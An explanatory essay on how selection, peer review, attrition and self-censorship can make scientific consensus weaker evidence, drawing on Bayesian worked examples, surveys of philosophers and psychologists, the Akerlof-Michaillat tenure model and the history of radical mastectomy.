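# Scientific consensus as a filter: how social pressure inside a field shapes which research programmes survive

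## What does it mean for a scientific consensus to act as a filter?

A scientific consensus is agreement among nearly all the recognised researchers in a field on a claim, theory or method. People outside the field rely heavily on it. Courts use it to decide between rival expert witnesses, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change issues consensus statements to give governments authoritative answers to disputed questions. This reliance assumes that the researchers came to agree by examining the evidence.

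A field can come to agree at least partly because the people who disagreed never joined, failed to win promotion, left or kept quiet. A filter, in this sense, is any stage of a scientific career or of publication that people or work agreeing with the majority pass more often than those that disagree. Doctoral admission, hiring, peer review and grant decisions can all be such stages. A consensus acts as a filter when it affects who and what gets through, and so helps to sustain itself.

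A consensus can act as a filter without anyone intending it. The philosopher Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that established authorities certify trainees once they have mastered the methods, and know or believe the propositions, that the authorities consider fundamental. A doctorate therefore partly certifies agreement with those authorities. This is usually harmless or even useful, since few people would want a geography department to employ someone who thinks the earth is flat. It becomes a problem when the evidence has not settled whether the required belief is true.

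### Consensus, research programmes and paradigms

How much agreement makes a consensus is partly a matter of convention. In *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, the philosopher Dellsén notes that a split of 51 to 49 is a mere majority, while requiring 100% agreement would rule out cases that everyone calls a consensus, such as the reported 97% agreement on human-caused global warming. Dellsén reserves "unanimity" for complete agreement and "dissent" for disagreement with a consensus position. The philosopher Miller likewise argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that it would be odd to conclude that there is no consensus that HIV causes AIDS because a few scientists deny it.

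Headcounts can also mislead. Dellsén imagines a theory that only a minority of a field endorses, but that minority includes everyone influential, and the rest have little say over what the field investigates and publishes. It seems natural to call that a consensus too. The word "recognised" in the definition also matters, because a field decides whom to recognise. If it stops counting dissenters as members, its measured agreement goes up.

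Consensus also doesn't require everyone to privately believe the theory. Miller gives the example of caloric, the invisible fluid that some eighteenth-century scientists identified with heat. Some thought the fluid was real and others treated it as a useful device, but they all reasoned with it. So a scientist who doubts the accepted theory can pass through the filter by working within it, and the doubt will not show up in the published record.

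A research programme is a line of work that shares core assumptions and has its own problems, methods and trained people. The idea comes from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked at the London School of Economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos thought that scientists protect a "hard core" of central claims and adjust a surrounding belt of auxiliary assumptions when predictions fail. For example, if a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and looks for another body pulling on the planet.

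Lakatos called a research programme progressive if each new version predicts surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. For example, Halley used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, and it did return. A programme is degenerating if it makes no new predictions, or only false ones. Lakatos insisted that a degenerating programme can recover, but it can do so only if somebody is still working on it. Filtering matters because a programme without students, posts or money will stop producing novel predictions whatever its merits, and to outsiders it may look much the same as one that has run out of ideas.

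A paradigm is the shared theory, methods and model problems that a field takes for granted. Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, used the word narrowly for a model solution that later researchers imitate, and broadly for the whole set of shared commitments. Kuhn held that ordinary research makes progress only when scientists are strongly committed to this set, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes instilling this commitment as a key element of scientific training. Dellsén argues that because the central theories are part of the paradigm, a person who rejects them without a workable alternative has more or less given up doing science in that discipline.

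Kuhn held that the power of rival ideas to solve puzzles almost always settles a scientific dispute. Some sociologists took his argument to mean that social pressure decides what scientists believe, but Kuhn rejected that reading.

A paradigm also gives a field a shared prior, which is how strongly its members believe a theory before they see new evidence. Suppose an experiment gives a result that is ten times as likely if a theory is true as if it is false. A researcher who started at 50% should now be about 91% confident in the theory. A researcher in a field whose shared prior was 1% should be at about 9%, and could reasonably go on ignoring the theory. Both have reasoned correctly, but if the second researcher's field then hires only people who share the 1% prior, it will respond to the next such experiment in the same way.

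### Selection and persuasion

A group can reach agreement through persuasion, which changes its members' minds, or through selection, which changes who its members are. Suppose that in a field of 100 researchers, 72 accept a theory and 28 doubt it. If 18 doubters change their minds, agreement rises to 90%. It also rises to 90% if 20 doubters leave and nobody replaces them, because 72 of the remaining 80 researchers accept the theory. A survey would give the same figure in both cases, although nobody changed their mind in the second.

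Max Planck, the physicist whose work began quantum theory, thought that new ideas win largely by the second route. In the English translation of 1950, which Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth* sets beside the German, Planck wrote that "A new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents". Instead the opponents eventually die, "and a new generation grows up that is familiar with it". This is Planck's principle. It is a claim about who is in the field, and it is silent on whether the arguments were any good. The young may prefer the new theory because they weighed the evidence with fresh eyes, or because it was in their textbooks. Planck was talking about truths, but nothing in the mechanism requires one, and a mistaken theory could spread in the same way. (How far the principle fits actual careers is an empirical question, and researchers have tested it.)

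In practice the two routes occur together. Dellsén writes that, on Kuhn's account, physics moved from Newtonian to relativistic theory partly because established physicists converted and partly because younger ones who found the new theory more exciting were recruited.

Persuasion does not always rest on evidence, either. In the early twentieth century the French physicist René Blondlot announced the discovery of N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist, and several colleagues then reported seeing them too. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén attributes the episode to Blondlot's standing in French science. Those physicists changed their minds without anyone leaving the field, but they were responding more to his reputation than to evidence.

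Filtering also differs from explicit suppression, which silences dissent by order, ban, threat or dismissal. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes such suppression in the Soviet Union. Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose doctrine rejected the existence of genes. The authorities arrested the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. In August 1948 the state ended genetics research. A filter needs no decree and leaves no victims of that kind, which makes it far milder but also much harder to document.

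### What agreement is worth as evidence

Why should an outsider care which route a field took? Because the route determines how much the agreement tells them about the theory.

Suppose an outsider has no idea whether a theory is true, and so gives it a probability of 0.5. The field is open, meaning that people join, stay and speak up whatever they think of the theory. If the theory is true, the probability that 90% of the field comes to accept it is 0.8. If it is false, that probability is 0.1, because data can mislead and false theories can become fashionable. The outsider now learns that 90% of the field accepts the theory.

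Picture 100 theories of this sort, 50 true and 50 false. The field would come to agree on 40 of the true ones and 5 of the false ones. So of the 45 theories that win agreement, 40 are true, and the outsider should move from 50% to 89%. As a formula:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

The size of the update depends only on the ratio of 0.8 to 0.1. Agreement is eight times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the outsider's odds by eight. An outsider who had started sceptical, at 10%, would end at 47%.

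If the field admits only believers, it will show at least 90% agreement whether the theory is true or false. The ratio is therefore one, and the outsider should stay at 50%.

Outsiders rarely know which kind of field they are looking at. Suppose they think that, whether or not the theory is true, the field is equally likely to be open or to admit only believers. The probability of agreement is then 0.9 if the theory is true (the average of 0.8 and 1) and 0.55 if it is false (the average of 0.1 and 1).

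| Kind of field | Chance of agreement if the theory is true | Chance of agreement if it is false | Outsider's confidence after seeing agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% |
| Admits only believers | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Could be either, at even odds | 0.9 | 0.55 | 62% |

Merely suspecting a filter removes most of the agreement's value as evidence. These numbers are invented, and real filters let some dissent through. But whatever the numbers, the more a filter raises the chance of agreement on a false theory relative to a true one, the weaker the agreement is as evidence.

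This reasoning extends Goldman's argument about pairs of experts. When an outsider knows that one expert believes a claim, learning that a second expert agrees adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman's clearest example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Even a second expert who agrees with the first only 80% or 40% of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same for true and false claims.

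Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Separately, the calculation for the closed field assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the supply of believers does not depend on whether the theory is true. If students look at the evidence before they choose a subject, a false theory may attract few of them, and a field that admits only believers will struggle to fill its posts. The field's size would then be some evidence for the theory, even though the agreement within it would not be. So the 50% figure is best seen as the limiting case, in which a field can always find enough believers.

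Experts in a filtered field may still think for themselves. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes two meanings of independence: making up one's own mind and bringing a different perspective. Selecting who enters a field can preserve the first while removing much of the second. Every member may have worked through the evidence alone and in good faith, with no pressure to conform, and still agree with the others because the field admitted people who were likely to reason that way.

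More agreement is therefore not always better evidence. Dellsén illustrates this with a field of 100 experts, in which an outsider knows that at least 51 accept a theory. The outsider thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink, in which nearly all of the other 49 copied the majority. Otherwise, each of the 49 judges independently and is right 90% of the time. On these assumptions, the theory gets its strongest support when 95 experts accept it. If all 100 accept it, the support falls to about the level that 86 would give, because copying would produce complete agreement and independent judgement usually would not. Dellsén offers the numbers only as an illustration, and the example concerns copying, not recruitment. But the same thing happens in the last row of the table above, where an outsider who starts out 50% confident that the field admits only believers should raise that to 69% on seeing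 the field agree.

None of this shows that a filtered consensus is false. The outsider in the example goes back to 50%, not below it. A filtered consensus may be right by luck, and Miller compares a belief of that kind to one formed by glancing at a broken watch just when it shows the correct time. Critics of a scientific orthodoxy often wrongly move from "they would have said that anyway" to "so they are wrong". The base rate is also against these critics, since, as Miller remarks in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, history has forgotten hundreds of misguided contrarians for every Galileo.

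Filtering makes agreement among researchers weaker evidence, but there are other kinds of evidence. Researchers who deny that HIV causes AIDS are marginalised, as Miller plainly says. But the case that HIV causes AIDS does not rest on how many researchers agree, since drugs that target the virus keep patients alive. An outsider who can check evidence of this sort need not stop at 50%, but should remember that a filter on grants or publication also affects which experiments exist to be checked.

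The two best-known alleged cases come from quantum mechanics and statistics. Critics allege that social pressure helped keep the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, developed by Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, dominant over its rivals, at least one of which predicts the same experimental results. Critics also allege that social pressure held back Bayesian statistical methods, which treat probability as a degree of belief and revise it as data come in. These methods remained a minority approach for most of the twentieth century.

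## How can dissent disappear when nobody forbids it?

In 1987 the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that an organisation's character comes from the people in it, and that those people become more alike over time without anyone planning it. In his attraction-selection-attrition account, people apply to places where they expect to fit in, the organisation picks the applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. The account doesn't require a formal employer. AURA Lab's *Attraction-selection-attrition framework* applies it to online communities, where some people feel welcome and others quietly leave for good.

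Scientific fields recruit in much the same way, but training lasts for years and may change what recruits believe. A member who disagrees can also stay in the field and keep quiet, in which case the field loses the dissent.

### How small biases add up

Suppose 30% of a cohort of 1,000 students doubt the field's main theory. To reach a settled career, students must get into a doctoral programme, finish it, find a permanent post and stay in it. At each stage, 40% of the doubters get through, compared with 50% of the other students.

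| After | Majority | Doubters | Doubters' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Admission | 350 | 120 | 26% |
| Doctorate | 175 | 48 | 22% |
| Permanent post | 88 | 19 | 18% |
| Staying on | 44 | 8 | 15% |

The doubters' share has halved. The 50% pass rate is arbitrary, because only the ratio between the two groups' rates affects the final share:

(0.3 × 0.8⁴) / (0.3 × 0.8⁴ + 0.7) = 0.15

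In a field that starts with 70% agreement, doubters who pass each hurdle at 60% of the majority's rate end up as about 5% of the survivors. If they pass at about 71% of the majority's rate, they end up as 10%, and most people would call the resulting 90% agreement a consensus.

A department that considers ten doubters over a decade would appoint four of them instead of five, and its members might not notice, because they could not tell that difference from luck. They could also truthfully cite the four appointments as evidence that the department hires doubters.

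This arithmetic assumes that nobody changes their mind and that all four hurdles are equally biased. But someone who has cleared three of them despite their doubts may be unusually good and have little trouble with the last. A lower pass rate also does not prove bias. If the theory is true, people who reject it may do worse work on average, and a fair committee would pass fewer of them. The example also follows a single cohort, whereas in formal models of whole fields the survivors choose and train the next one.

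### Who applies, and what training changes

*Do People Make the Place?* tested Schneider's account of how people sort themselves before anyone selects them. It compared people who had job offers from two organisations and had to accept one. Those who chose one organisation differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in any of the other needs measured. This is weak support for the account, at least as regards personality.

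Beliefs may sort people more strongly, and philosophy of religion is a good place to look for this because many students arrive with a view on whether God exists. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) compares three earlier surveys, in which roughly 60% to 73% of philosophers of religion were theists, against 12% to 24% of other philosophers. An outsider might read this gap as expert testimony, since the people who know the arguments best are the most likely to believe, but it may also arise because believers are more likely to take up the subject.

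De Cruz recruited philosophers of religion through a mailing list and blogs, asked them open questions, and analysed 139 replies. Among the respondents, 61% were theists, nearly all of them Christian. When asked why they had specialised in the subject, 44% mentioned their religious upbringing or identity, 33% mentioned philosophical interest, and only 7% mentioned a wish to defend or spread their faith.

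She also asked whether their beliefs had changed. Of the 85 theists, 11 had once been atheists or agnostics. Of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been religious believers. If nobody had switched, these 118 people would have included 86 believers instead of 85, so conversions explain almost none of the gap between philosophers of religion and their colleagues. Several of those who lost their faith did so as undergraduates, before they had specialised.

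This fits selection at entry much better than persuasion by the arguments, but De Cruz could only question people who were still in the field. Her sample would miss a philosopher who lost their faith and moved into ethics, and if many did so, some of what looks like selection at entry would be due to people leaving. The replies are also self-reports, and De Cruz expects philosophers to understate the influence of anything other than argument because they like to think of themselves as persuaded by arguments.

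De Cruz thinks that learning about self-selection alone gives a Christian philosopher no reason to become less confident, since a religious upbringing does not make someone worse at philosophy. She is more worried about the positions that nobody examines. Her sample contained one Muslim and four Jewish theists, and the field has a large literature on the Christian Trinity but very little on Mormon or Jain doctrines. A philosopher who has never seen the alternatives worked out has some reason to be less sure of their own view. Draper and Nichols (2013), in *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion*, also complain of partisanship. They write that a theist could consistently admit that horrendous evil is strong evidence against God and hold that stronger evidence outweighs it, but that such admissions almost never occur.

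Economists have had a similar argument about their own students. Standard economic theory often assumes that people pursue their own interests, and critics say that students learn to do the same. Frank, Gilovich and Regan defended a version of this charge in the 1990s, partly with evidence from prisoner's dilemma games. In these games, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. They concluded that anyone who denied that economics training inhibits cooperation faced "a heavy burden of proof". But students who have met these games in class may treat them as a test and give the textbook answer, which may not be how they behave elsewhere.

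In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, Frey and Meier (2003) observed students outside the laboratory. Every semester, the University of Zurich asked students on the registration renewal form whether to give 7 Swiss francs to a loan fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. Frey and Meier had the answers of 28,586 students over five semesters, nearly 97,000 decisions. Students of economics and business gave to at least one fund 62% of the time, and other students 69% of the time.

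Among first-year students, who made their first choice before attending any lectures, 68% of those studying economics gave, compared with 73% of the rest. University teaching cannot explain that difference, but school may have played a part, because students from high schools with an economics orientation were about 4 percentage points less likely to give. Frey and Meier could not tell whether those schools attracted less generous pupils or made pupils less generous, but they still found a gap among new students after accounting for schooling.

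Later in the degree the raw gap was wider, at 56% against 70%, but most of it came from students who had chosen business economics, who gave in 54% of their decisions. Those who had chosen economics proper gave in 66%, and Frey and Meier conclude that they were no more selfish than the average student. The two groups took separate courses, and if economic theory were making people selfish, the effect would probably be clearest among the students of economics proper, who studied more of it.

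Other studies disagree, partly because they measure different things. Frey and Meier report that Carter and Irons, who used a bargaining game, concluded that economists are "born, not made". Yezer and colleagues dropped envelopes of cash in classrooms and found that economics students were, if anything, more likely to return them. But when Blais and Young gave Canadian students a 10-to-12-minute talk on the rational-choice model of voting during an election campaign, the students' turnout fell by 7 percentage points as a result. So teaching can change behaviour quickly, even if it does not explain why economics students in Zurich gave less.

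*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) compares philosophers' answers to 30 questions asked in both the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys, the second of which had 1,785 respondents. It measures the "swing" towards each view, which is the change in its support relative to the average for all the answers on offer. Among people who answered both times, most swings were under 2 percentage points, but some swings across comparable departments were several times larger. Belief in a priori knowledge, which does not rest on experience, gained 4.3 points across departments, while the people who answered twice moved slightly away from it.

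Bourget and Chalmers attribute much, but not all, of the difference between departments and continuing members to younger philosophers who had not taken the first survey. This is roughly what Planck's principle would predict, but it does not show whether the newcomers had better reasons than their elders. A small swing also does not prove that few individuals changed their minds, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

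Theism and generosity are unusual because people often have them before they start university. Hardly anyone starts with a firm view on how to interpret a statistical test, so training probably matters more on technical questions. De Cruz retells an observation by the philosopher G. A. Cohen that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted the distinction between truths that hold by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") and truths that depend on how the world is, while most Harvard students rejected it. This is only an anecdote, but students are unlikely to have chosen between the two universities on that basis.

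### Whom a field hires and publishes

Some selection is deliberate. According to the review *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, many academics say they would be willing to discriminate against conservatives in hiring, promotion, grants and publication. This is a form of homophily, the tendency to favour people like oneself. Such discrimination can also filter out scientific views. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked professors about ten contested empirical claims and found that political views correlated with belief in all ten. A department that turned away conservatives would therefore also lose some of its scientific disagreement, even if its hiring committee never considered candidates' scientific views.

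A reviewer who reasons honestly can also filter out dissent. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that a theory is true and 80% sure that a certain lab is sound. Sound labs report the correct result 95% of the time, and unsound labs report at random. How much should the reviewer trust the lab after reading the result in a paper it submits?

Among 1,000 papers like this one, the reviewer would expect 800 to come from sound labs and 200 from unsound ones. The reviewer expects 724 of the sound labs' papers to support the theory: 722 because the theory is true and the lab got it right, and 2 because the theory is false and the lab got it wrong. Unsound labs supply another 100 supporting papers. After a supporting result, the reviewer's trust that the lab is sound therefore rises from 80% to 724 in 824, or 88%. The contrary papers are the remaining 76 from sound labs and 100 from unsound ones, so after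 a contrary result trust falls to 76 in 176, or 43%.

The result should also change the reviewer's confidence in the theory:

| Result | Trust in the lab | Confidence in the theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 80% | 95% |
| Supports the theory | 88% | 99% |
| Contradicts the theory | 43% | 76% |

Suppose the reviewer recommends only papers from labs that are more likely sound than not. The reviewer will then recommend every paper that supports the theory and none that contradict it, even though the standard seems fair and the reviewer bears nobody any ill will. Adding a second or third reviewer with the same prior will not help. A reviewer who was 50% sure of the theory would still think the lab 80% likely to be sound, whatever the paper reported.

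If the theory is true, this rule works quite well. The reviewer would pass 860 of the 1,000 papers, and 88% of those would come from sound labs. If the theory is false, the reviewer would pass only 140 papers, 100 of them from unsound labs. Most of the sound labs' papers would be rejected because they reached the right answer.

Still, it is often sensible to judge a lab by its result. Anyone who reads that a lab has built a perpetual motion machine should conclude that the lab made a mistake, because the evidence against such machines is enormous and does not depend on that lab. It also matters that the reviewer counts the result against the theory as well as the lab. An honest reviewer who sees all the results will then soon stop believing the theory. In the example, one contrary result lowers confidence in the theory from 95% to 76%, a second from a separate lab lowers it to about 33%,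 and a third lowers it to about 8%.

The reasoning becomes circular when belief in the theory keeps contrary evidence from counting as much as it should. One way this happens is that a reviewer counts the prior twice. If the reviewer lowers their trust in the lab to 43% because its result was contrary, then uses that lower figure to weigh the same result, their confidence in the theory falls only to 89% instead of 76%. It is worse when journals never print the contrary results. Each new reviewer then starts again at 95%, and ten sound labs could find the same thing without any reviewer learning of more than one. The problem is worst when the 95% itself came from a literature that earlier reviewers had filtered in this way.

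A reviewer can avoid much of this by judging the lab on something other than its answer, for instance by reading the methods before the results, or by asking how the lab does on a sample whose contents are already known. (Whether real referees behave like the one in this example is a question for experiments.)

### Who leaves

The people who leave a group are rarely a random sample of it. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) suggests that the most sceptical members leave first after a setback, which raises the average conviction of those who remain. He compares this to a way of cooling atoms, in which physicists hold the atoms in a trap that only unusually fast ones can escape. Each escaping atom takes more than its share of the energy, so the average energy of the rest falls.

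Suppose ten researchers' confidence in a theory is 95, 95, 90, 90, 85, 85, 80, 80, 60 and 40%. The average is 80%. If the two most doubtful leave, the average rises to 87.5%, though nobody has become more confident. The two at 80% used to be average and are now the group's most doubtful members. Yudkowsky advises groups to be slow to eject their outliers because, once they have gone, somebody more moderate becomes the oddball. Those who remain also hear fewer objections, which may make each of them more confident.

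The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence for the mechanism is thin. Yudkowsky wanted to explain why some cults seem to come back stronger after a failed prophecy, and *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* relies on anecdotes: a cult member who walked out as soon as the flying saucer failed to land, the split among followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, and a mailing list that libertarians abandoned after a small group kept insulting them. It is also in doubt whether cults do come back stronger. A reader of the essay quotes a 2011 *Slate* article in which Vaughan Bell writes that none of the later studies of failed prophecies found the redoubled recruiting that the classic study had predicted, and that most of the groups made only minor adjustments to their beliefs. The idea is not entirely new either, since a commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example* credits the political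 theorist Russell Hardin with an earlier version.

Scientific fields also differ from cults and mailing lists in ways that probably weaken the effect. A researcher who leaves gives up ten years of training, so a mildly annoyed sceptic will usually stay. Those who do leave may move to a neighbouring field and continue the argument from there, which someone who leaves a flying-saucer cult cannot do. The effect should be strongest early in a career, when people have less to lose by leaving and nobody records their reasons.

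### Who stays silent

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting in public what one privately thinks or wants because of how others would react. For example, a professor might vote to hire a candidate whose approach they consider hopeless because the rest of the department seems keen. Self-censorship is milder, since the person only withholds a professional view.

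A divided field can look united when doubters speak up less often than believers. Suppose half of a field accepts a theory and half doubts it, but four in five believers speak up and only two in five doubters do. Then doubters make up a third of the people a student hears from. If the student also has doubts but takes this as the balance of opinion and keeps quiet, the next student will hear from even fewer doubters.

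Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a group whose members privately reject a view while each assumes that most of the others hold it. Gizmodo's *What percentage of philosophers believe in God* reports that Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to guess the results of the 2009 PhilPapers survey, and concluded that philosophers had "quite inaccurate beliefs" about the distribution of views in the profession. This shows that academics can misjudge their colleagues' views, which makes pluralistic ignorance possible, but it doesn't show that silence caused the errors, since people may just not have asked.

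Silence may weaken people's judgment as well as hide their opinions. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (Galindo-Silva, 2026) models a group whose members lose the ability to judge routines if they stop questioning them. Colleagues see the question but not the motive behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that hostile troublemakers ask 5 awkward questions a year. If conscientious members ask 45, only one awkward question in ten is hostile, and colleagues have little reason to think badly of anyone who asks one. If conscientious members ask only 5, half are hostile, and anyone who asks risks being taken for a troublemaker. The same wish for approval can therefore sustain either regular questioning or silence.

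In the second kind of group, people eventually stop forming independent views, so there is little left to suppress. Protecting dissenters releases whatever dissent already exists, but new judgement forms only gradually, as members come up for a fresh decision about whether to maintain it. Galindo-Silva also shows that an outsider watching how members behave often cannot tell how much judgement they are holding back and how much never formed. The paper is a mathematical model, so it shows that such a trap is possible but not how common it is.

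Finding out what people are holding back requires asking them in private. Clark and colleagues invited 4,603 US psychology professors to take an anonymous survey in 2021, and 470 answered. The survey covered ten claims that had emerged as taboo in earlier interviews, for example that men and women evolved different psychological characteristics. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that each claim was true and how reluctant they would be to share their view.

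Every claim had some professors who were certain it was true and others who were certain it was false, and for six of the ten the average rating was within 10 points of the middle. Average self-censorship ranged from 26 to 50 across the claims. For nine claims, the more strongly professors believed the claim, the more they censored themselves, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.50. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, where professors who doubted it censored themselves more. In each case those with the less welcome opinion said less, so someone who relied on conferences and faculty meetings would probably get a skewed picture of what psychologists think.

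The professors mostly feared other people's disapproval. On the same scale, fear of attacks on social media averaged 64 and fear of ostracism by peers 55, while fear of being fired averaged 18. Tenured and untenured professors censored themselves almost equally, at 40 and 41. Clark and colleagues suggest that this is because tenure protects a professor's job but doesn't prevent ostracism. People who spent a decade being careful to win tenure may also have found the habit hard to drop. A survey taken at a single moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

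Clark and colleagues asked the respondents what they would support doing to a scholar who offered genetic or evolutionary explanations for race or sex differences in outcomes such as careers and income. Support averaged 93 for ordinary scientific criticism but only 15 for ostracism, 15 for refusing to hire or promote the scholar and 12 for refusing to publish their work. This looks like pluralistic ignorance, with many professors fearing a hostility that few of their colleagues feel. But a few hostile colleagues may be enough to justify the fear. If one colleague in ten would punish a dissenter, and six colleagues judge a promotion case, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the six would punish the candidate for dissenting. Clark and colleagues leave open whether professors misjudge the majority or fairly estimate the risk from the minority.

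These figures are uncertain because nine in ten of the professors invited did not reply. Those who felt strongly about taboos may have been more willing to answer, which would inflate the figures, or the most worried may have avoided even an anonymous form, which would lower them. People willing to punish a colleague may also be reluctant to admit it. Clark and colleagues raise most of these problems themselves, and suggest handing out unmarked paper forms at conferences and collecting them in sealed envelopes.

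The choice of topics also makes it hard to generalise from the survey to the rest of science. The ten claims were chosen because they were taboo, and nearly all of them concern race, sex or politics. A psychologist who doubts a popular theory of memory risks a bad review and perhaps some awkwardness with colleagues, but is unlikely to face a campaign on social media. Self-censorship over that sort of doubt may be much rarer, or only less dramatic, but the survey did not cover it.

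## Can selection by colleagues keep a worse theory dominant?

Filtering is most worrying when the doubters have the better theory but still lose. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen over many generations of scientists.

### The tenure model

The field has two paradigms. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Each scientist with tenure (a permanent post) works within one paradigm and trains students, who adopt it and never switch. When a student comes up for tenure, a randomly chosen tenured scientist judges the case. Students who get tenure train their own students until they retire, and the rest leave academia.

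Candidates from the better paradigm tend to do better research, because their paradigm explains more and predicts more accurately. But research also depends on skill and luck, so even a fair judge will sometimes turn down a better-paradigm candidate or appoint a worse-paradigm one. The model uses these quantities:

- α (alpha) is the chance that a fair judge turns down a better-paradigm candidate.
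- β (beta) is the chance that a fair judge gives tenure to a worse-paradigm candidate.
- 1 − β is the power of the field, meaning how reliably it turns away people who work from the worse paradigm before any bias is added.
- ε (epsilon) is the strength of the judges' homophily, from 0 to 1. Judges from the worse paradigm make both mistakes more often, by a factor of 1 + ε. Judges from the better paradigm make both less often, by a factor of 1 − ε.
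- σ (sigma) is the share of tenured scientists who work within the better paradigm.
- λ (lambda) is the rate at which each tenured scientist trains students.

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.4 (so power is 0.6) and ε is 0.2. The chances of getting tenure are then:

| Candidate's paradigm | Fair judge | Judge from the better paradigm | Judge from the worse paradigm | Average if 10% of judges are from the better paradigm |
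| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better | 50% | 60% | 40% | 42% |
| Worse | 40% | 32% | 48% | 46% |

Judges from both paradigms are equally biased towards their own side. But when only 10% of tenured scientists belong to the better paradigm, nine candidates in ten face a judge from the worse one, which is enough to give the worse paradigm's candidates the better chance of selection. The better paradigm's share then shrinks, so its candidates meet even fewer friendly judges and its share shrinks further.

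The equation for the share is:

rate of change of σ = λ × σ × (1 − σ) × J

J is the tenure rate of better-paradigm candidates minus that of the others. The share grows when J is positive and falls when J is negative. The terms σ and (1 − σ) make it move slowly when nearly everyone is on one side. J itself depends on the share:

J = 1 − (α + β)(1 + ε − 2εσ)

Setting J to zero gives the threshold share:

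σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))]

In the example, the threshold is about 22%. At that share, each kind of candidate gets tenure 44% of the time. The better paradigm eventually takes over the field if it starts above the threshold and dies out if it starts below.

Raising power from 0.6 to 0.7 removes the trap. At a 10% share, better-paradigm candidates would still get tenure 42% of the time, but worse-paradigm candidates would get it only 35% of the time. The better paradigm wins from any starting share once power reaches α + ε/(1 + ε), which is about 0.67 here. Akerlof and Michaillat report that the worse paradigm can still win if a committee decides each case, or if better-paradigm scientists are more biased or train more students than their rivals.

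### Does weak evidence only slow a field down?

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that the social sciences' lack of experimental evidence slows the weeding out of false theories but does not prevent it. In the model, this is true if the judges are fair (ε = 0), because J is then 1 − α − β, whatever the share. In the example that is 0.1, so better-paradigm candidates always have a 10-point advantage, even if only one tenured scientist in a hundred agrees with them. Lower power would shrink this advantage and slow the better paradigm's growth, but not reverse either. If the judges are biased, the advantage depends on who already holds the posts.

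Akerlof and Michaillat compare selection by colleagues to an experiment with flour beetles. In the 1950s and 1960s, entomologists at the University of Chicago put two species together in jars of flour, expecting the one better suited to the environment to win every time. One species always died out, but it was not always the same one. The beetles ate more of the other species' eggs than of their own, so the species that did better alone could lose in competition.

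Friedman also took the "continued use and acceptance" of the assumption that firms maximise profits as evidence that it was valid. If a worse paradigm can entrench itself, an assumption's survival is weaker evidence of its validity than he thought.

But the model mainly describes where a field ends up, and getting there could take a very long time. Suppose careers last 30 years and the field in the example stays the same size. With fair judges, the better paradigm would need about 280 years to grow from 10% to 50%. With ε at 0.2, it would take nearly two centuries to shrink from 10% to 5%. Someone who spent a whole career in either field would see almost no change. Chance would also matter more than bias in a small field. Among 100 tenured scientists, it could easily move the share by a few percentage points over a career, while the bias would move it by less than one. With a stronger bias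 (ε at 0.5), the fall from 10% to 5% would take only about 43 years.

So Friedman's argument is not very reassuring even where it is correct. The trap is urgent only if the bias is fairly strong.

### Radical mastectomy

Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate the model with several historical cases, including breast cancer surgery. William Halsted of Johns Hopkins introduced radical mastectomy in the United States in 1892. The operation, which removes the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit, was highly debilitating. In 1961 the surgeon George Crile published a comparison of matched groups of patients from the Cleveland Clinic. Those who had the radical operation survived no better than those who had much less invasive surgery. In 1968, radical mastectomy still made up 86% of surgical treatments for breast cancer.

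More than ten years passed before researchers began a large randomised trial, and leading cancer surgeons fiercely opposed it. The editor of the American Cancer Society's journal called using such trials to choose patients' treatment "scientific Russian roulette". The results came out in 1981 and confirmed Crile's finding. Mortality was the same, but women who had the smaller operations were in much better condition.

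In the model's terms, the field had low power even though a good test was available, because promotion did not depend on the test. Trainees became surgeons by showing that they could perform a radical mastectomy, whether or not they had taken Crile's figures seriously.

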